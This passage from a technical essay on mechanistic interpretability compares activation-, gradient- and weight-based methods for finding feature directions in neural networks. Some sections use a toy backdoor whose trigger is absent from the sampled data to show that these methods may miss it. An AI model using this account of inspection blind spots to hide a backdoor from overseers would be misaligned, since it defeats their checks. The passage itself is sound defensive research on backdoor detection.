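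Nanda and colleagues found the reading directions in the weights. They multiplied the matrices that lead from the network's 512 MLP neurons to its scores for the 113 answers. Across the answers, the product's entries oscillate almost entirely at the five frequencies. A sine and a cosine for each frequency give ten directions in the space of neuron activations, and a matrix built from these ten differs from the product by less than 0.55% of the product's size.

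They then checked that the activations along those directions match the account's predictions. Along each direction, a multiple of the sine or cosine of w_k(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. The five frequencies together explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

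Even here, activations alone would have given a slightly wrong answer. The network's table of input vectors contains six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five. A method that found the best description of those vectors would have included the sixth.

The result also identifies planes more firmly than single directions. cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is a dot product of two points on a circle, so rotating both points by the same angle doesn't change it. Within the plane for frequency 14, any two perpendicular directions would serve as well as the sine and cosine, which come from the arbitrary choice to start counting answers at 0.

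### Why it worked, and how easily it might not have

The inputs were few enough to list, and D contains every input the network was built to handle, so no atypical feature could appear only outside D. Olah's exception therefore applies here without any difficult theory.

Each feature also varied widely. Every possible remainder occurs equally often over all 12,769 inputs, so each of the ten sines and cosines has variance ½ and no two of them correlate. None of these directions is dormant or nearly dormant, which is the problem that arises elsewhere. If D were narrowed to inputs with b = 0, the answer would always be a, and the explanation "the network copies its first input" would predict every answer. If D were narrowed to inputs where a + b leaves the remainder 37, all ten quantities would be constant, and the directions would be dormant even though the network's weights were the same.

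The network had 512 neurons for ten directions, so it didn't need to put the features in superposition. Early in training it used the spare capacity to memorise, and it was soon perfect on the training inputs but poor on the rest. The rotation-based mechanism then grew alongside the memorised answers, which weight decay removed only later. Without regularisation, the network never switched to general rules. While both mechanisms were present, both favoured the right answers on the training inputs, so an explanation scored only on those inputs could have described the wrong mechanism. The difference between the two was visible on the inputs held back from training.

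The output was also unusually informative. The network produces 113 scores for each input, and the full pattern of scores clearly shows the five frequencies. Explaining the variance of the scores therefore required far more of the mechanism than explaining the network's answers, which can be predicted without any frequencies by the rule "add and take the remainder". If the network had output a single number, as in ARC's diamond example, its outputs would have revealed much less of the mechanism.

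Small changes to the task can make the explanation less complete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeats the analysis for addition and extends it to subtraction. Keeping only the main frequencies halved the loss for addition but raised it from about 0.0000001 to 0.71 for subtraction, because the subtraction network also depended on several weaker frequencies that the usual criterion had left out.

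No one could have predicted the five frequencies from the data either, because the random starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network ends up with, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks trained on every possible input, in which each neuron settles on a single frequency. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with just one neuron can fail to settle on one frequency and memorise instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. Two networks can therefore give the same answers to all 12,769 questions while using different directions.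 Covering every input made it possible to confirm the directions of one particular network, but finding them still required looking inside it.

Researchers cannot test a language model on every possible input. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 125 trillion texts just three tokens long. They have to work with a sample, and they need reason to believe that the sample activates every feature the model uses.

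## Do gradients and weights show directions that activations hide?

For each input in a sample, a researcher can calculate gradients as well as activations. Gradients measure how the rest of the network would respond to a small change in the activations. The weights are also available, and they don't depend on the sample. Several methods use gradients or weights to choose directions. They are better than activation-only methods at leaving out directions that the network ignores, but they help much less with finding directions that matter only on inputs outside D.

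### Principal components of the gradient

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation has one entry for each number in the activation, and that entry is the rate at which the output changes with the number. In the network that approximates x², the output is y = w·h, where h holds the four neurons and w their output weights. If later layers go on to compute g(y), then

∂g/∂h = g′(y) w,

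E[(∂g/∂h)(∂g/∂h)ᵀ] = E[g′(y)²] wwᵀ.

Every gradient is a multiple of w, so PCA of the gradients returns only the direction the network uses. PCA of the activations had ranked a direction with no effect first. The researcher has to skip the usual step of subtracting the mean. If y is itself the output, the gradient equals w on every input, so subtracting the mean would leave only zeros. PCA also squares the gradients, so opposite effects don't cancel, whereas they can in the Jacobian lens.

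The method is less exact when a layer has several reading directions. Suppose one output reads along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71). Adding up the squared gradients for both gives principal components at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, neither of which is a direction the network reads along. In a larger layer, the method would find the right plane but the wrong directions within it. A layer also has no more principal components than dimensions, so the components can't include all the reading directions of a layer in superposition.

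*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) combines activations with gradients. It starts with the principal components of the activations and uses derivatives to find combinations of them that matter to the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in a network with only linear layers, this pairs up directions in neighbouring layers so that each one affects only its partner. Researchers also checked graphs of the interactions between layers by hand. Across five training runs, they found about 14 irrelevant features among the principal components of a middle layer and three in the new basis. In the final layer, the principal components included many irrelevant features and the new basis included none.

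Gradients can also reveal some dormant directions. In the earlier backdoor example, causal scrubbing couldn't show whether the output f + k depended on k, because k was zero throughout D. The gradient of the output with respect to (f, g, k) is (1, 0, 1) on every input in D, which reveals the dependence. A method that also requires activations to vary along a direction would miss it.

This works only because the output responds to even a small amount of k. If k mattered only above a threshold that no input in D reaches, the gradient would miss it. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, but this hardly helps. The gradient of GELU, a common choice, is smaller than 0.00001 in magnitude at an input of −5. Networks in superposition need thresholds to suppress interference, so a rare feature may well affect the output only above such a threshold. Gradients on D would then be as uninformative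 about it as the activations are.

### Dictionaries that learn from effects

A dictionary can have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so several researchers have tried to add information about effects to dictionary learning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes setting an ordinary dictionary's active latents to zero or doubling them in a four-layer transformer, and comparing the increase in loss with that from other changes of similar size. The preliminary results suggested that the dictionary's directions have more effect than expected by chance, but some latents could still describe patterns the network ignores.

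The same update proposes attribution dictionary learning. The attribution of a latent is its strength multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that strength, which approximates how much the latent affects the loss. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list of latents and L the model's loss, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z ⊙ ∇_z L‖₁ + β|(h − ĥ)·∇_h L|.

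Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, and λ, α and β are coefficients. The first two terms are those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The third favours dictionaries in which only a few latents affect the loss on each input, and the last penalises reconstruction errors that affect the loss. In the earlier example, the output was the activation's second number, which varied less than the first. An ordinary autoencoder that could keep only one number would keep the first. With a large enough β, it would keep the second, because the gradient along the first is zero and dropping it adds nothing to the last term.

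Anthropic tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer and found the features "about equally good" compared with its normal ones, but didn't consider the trial conclusive. A researcher who trained with a related penalty found it very sensitive to its settings, though his experiment had other complications. Attributions to the loss also become tiny when a model is confident and correct. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is only −0.001. The latents that produced the answer then look almost irrelevant, even though removing them might change the answer.

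A smaller change is to use gradients only to choose which latents to keep. An ordinary TopK autoencoder tends to neglect features with small activations but large effects. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice depend on gradients as well as activations. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserve the model's performance better, and it reports some evidence that its latents are more effective for steering. But the method still calculates gradients on sampled inputs, so it can't detect a threshold that no sampled input crosses.

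### Training a dictionary on the output

The most direct way to make a dictionary preserve behaviour is to put its reconstruction back into the model and train on the result. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this while leaving the model's own weights fixed. Their end-to-end dictionaries minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁,

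where y is the model's original distribution over next tokens, ŷ is the distribution after the replacement, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. There is no reward for reconstructing the activation itself. A variant adds the squared difference between the original and new activations at every later layer.

They tested these dictionaries on GPT-2 Small. The table compares three dictionaries for the activations entering layer 6. All three raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

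| Training | Increase in loss | Latents active per token | Latents in use overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Preserve the output | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The ordinary dictionary therefore activates more than twice as many latents as the output-trained one for the same performance. At equal sparsity, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary dictionary did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary dictionary more data or more latents made no noticeable difference.

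However, a dictionary trained only to preserve outputs can use different directions from the network. Two such dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights learned quite different features, and the activations in later layers were very different from the originals. Braun and colleagues warn that such a dictionary might rely on a response in a later layer that the network doesn't normally use. Since different sets of directions gave similar outputs, this is good experimental evidence that explaining the output on D doesn't by itself identify the directions the network uses.

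Training dictionaries to preserve the later activations largely fixed this problem. These dictionaries learned similar features from different starting weights, and they kept later activations about as close to the originals as ordinary dictionaries did. Their features were also at least as easy to describe. But ordinary dictionaries were repeatable in this test too, so repeatability doesn't establish that the directions are right. The training term that preserves later activations also brings back some pressure to reproduce variation that doesn't affect the output.

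These methods still depend on D, and Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that helps to explain behaviour on the training distribution. If a dictionary has a limited number of latents, training will tend to assign them to the features that reduce the average error most, so it is again likely to leave out very rare features.

### Learning what a layer does

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. Instead of reconstructing one activation, it receives the MLP's input h and learns to predict the MLP's output, usually by minimising

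‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(Uh + b) and T(h) = Vz + c.

Each transcoder latent has its own reading direction, a row of U, and its own writing direction, a column of V. An ordinary dictionary latent may affect a later one through many neurons, which makes the connection hard to follow, whereas a transcoder replaces those neurons with a few active latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders can effectively break computations involving MLPs into interpretable circuits.

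Predicting a layer's output can remove patterns that come only from the data. In the earlier example of points on a circle, an ordinary dictionary used twelve directions, although the network only computed x + y. A transcoder for a layer that outputs x + y needs only two latents, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y), and both read along the 45-degree line, which is the direction the network uses.

But if the layer only rotates the circle, its output is a circle too. A transcoder can reproduce the rotation exactly with four latents, one for each sign of x and y, of which two are usually active. It can do almost as well with twelve latents, one for each arc, of which only one is active at a time. A strong enough sparsity penalty therefore favours the twelve arcs, even though the layer treats every point on the circle alike. Statistical structure can pass through any number of layers this way without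 any of them using it. A transcoder also has to predict the parts of its layer's output that later layers ignore.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a small language model. Nearly all the latents were used at both sizes, and the geometry of the larger sets suggested that they mostly split the smaller sets' features more finely. The same pattern appeared in cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. If the number of features a method finds depends mainly on how many latents it has, we can't infer from it how many features the network has.

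### Splitting the weights

A full weight matrix is hard to interpret directly, so parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts with separate jobs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for components with three properties:

- together they add up to the network's weights
- as few as possible are needed for each input
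- each is as simple as possible

APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, runs the network with only the top few, and trains them to reproduce the original output. It measures simplicity mainly by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix reads from or writes to. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to choose in advance how many should be active, and the recovered weights in one toy model were about 10% too small.

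Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures the activation along V and writes the result along U, so it specifies a reading direction and a writing direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

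For each input x, a small learned function gives each subcomponent an importance g(x) between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g(x) and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. A separate penalty keeps g(x) low, so a subcomponent should get a high importance only if the output depends on it. Because the random numbers vary independently, the output has to stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is weakened or removed. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because the errors from removing two subcomponents together might cancel.

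The method recovered the known directions in toy networks. In Elhage and colleagues' network with five features in two dimensions, and in a larger one with 40 features in ten, the subcomponents matched the columns of W with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and had lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a layer that copied its two-number input, the method found the five feature directions and only two subcomponents for the copying layer, though it could have used 20 per matrix. A transcoder for that layer could keep adding narrower latents. In parameter decomposition, such latents would have to sum to the original weights and not disrupt the network's output when left on.

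Even in a toy network, the right way to decompose the weights isn't always obvious. One network used 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. APD split the neurons' output weights into roughly one component per feature. The 2025 method instead found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests that the output weights act as a single component of rank 50. The 2025 paper attributes the earlier answer to a poor choice of how many components to activate, but the researchers had originally considered both answers possible.

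### From toy networks to language models

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), introduced by Bushnaq and colleagues in 2026, is the first method in this line of work to decompose a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and VPD splits all 24 of its weight matrices other than the word embeddings into subcomponents. The training objective has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output when unimportant subcomponents are weakened, either at random or by an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. Two more penalise importance and how often each subcomponent is important. The last penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

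They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used, with about 205 active at each token. Many had recognisable roles. One in an attention layer responds to "it", and another, spread over several heads, directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the second one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others from the same matrix had little effect on average attention. They also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one subcomponent by hand. When they varied the method's capacity eightfold, the number of subcomponents it used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (by a different count), unlike with the transcoders.

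The decomposition is far from complete. Running the model with only the subcomponents marked as important raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also still move the output away from the original, with an average divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not perfect robustness, because an adversary can combine small amounts of random interference that would never matter otherwise.

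In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed only one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B, the largest model in this work so far. Their method trains a sparse dictionary on the activations and uses each latent to switch a rank-one component on or off. The active components have to reproduce the matrix's own output, so training doesn't need to pass a signal through the rest of the network. They also show that a transcoder can be treated as a special case of this decomposition.

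Cao and colleagues compared their method with VPD by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20, the score expected by chance. Some of the gap may come from treating a component as active whenever its importance was above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that VPD's scores improved drastically when they ignored importance values below 0.1. The test also measures only how coherent a component's inputs are, so a high score doesn't establish that the component's directions are correct.

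### What still depends on the data

The weights don't depend on D, and neither does the requirement that the subcomponents add up to them. A decomposition that meets this requirement must therefore include a dormant reading direction somewhere among its subcomponents, while an explanation of outputs can leave it out. But everything that determines how to divide the weights depends on sampled inputs, including the importance values, the penalties on them and the tests of whether the output changes. Cao and colleagues similarly say that the weights alone don't specify which components the model uses.

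In the backdoor example, the weights that read (f, g, k) are (1, 0, 1), and k is zero on D. One decomposition has a single component, (1, 0, 1). Another has (1, 0, 0), which is always important, and (0, 0, 1), which never is. A third has (1, 0, 5) and (0, 0, −4). All three add up to the right weights, need one important component per input, and give the same outputs on D, even when unimportant components are weakened by any amount. None of VPD's five terms distinguishes between them, though only the second decomposition isolates the backdoor. The adversary can't distinguish them either, because it varies the weights while the inputs still come from D, and changing the weight on k has no effect while k is zero.

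Even a perfectly isolated subcomponent could be overlooked. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. One that is fully important for a single token in 10 million has an average importance ten times lower, so they would treat it as unused, along with about 29,000 others. They acknowledge that the choice of data matters when they suggest decomposing a model on a narrow subset to save time, which they say "would not surface all the model's subcomponents".

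The method that reached eight billion parameters depends on D even more. Cao and colleagues left out the extra terms VPD uses for the weights and for ablations, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components therefore only have to reproduce the matrix's output on sampled text and needn't add up to the matrix. If a weight reads a direction that is idle on that text, the decomposition can omit that direction.

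### A feature missing from the data

None of these experiments tests whether a method can recover the direction of a feature that is absent from its data. In the toy experiments, the decomposition used examples of every feature, and nobody has a full list of the features in the language models. One could easily run the test by training a toy network on five features, decomposing it using inputs in which the fifth feature is always zero, and checking whether the fifth direction still gets its own subcomponent.

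The objective gives no reason to expect a separate subcomponent for a fifth feature that is absent from the training data. Suppose the five feature directions form a regular pentagon, and consider only the matrix W that compresses the features into two dimensions. The fifth direction is then 1.618 times the sum of its two neighbours. The subcomponents for those neighbours can therefore also read the fifth feature, each with a weight of 1.618. The four subcomponents then add up exactly to W, and they behave just like the correct ones on inputs without the fifth feature. A spare subcomponent might still pick up the fifth direction during training, but nothing in the data would favour this.

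In this toy network, anyone could find the missing direction by looking at the fifth column of W, because each column belongs to a known feature. The features inside a language model aren't labelled this way.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which could help in some cases. If someone had inserted a backdoor by fine-tuning, this difference would contain that change whether or not D included the trigger, and it might be much simpler than the full weights. But it would also contain every other change from the same fine-tuning, and separating the changes by importance would again require inputs on which they matter.
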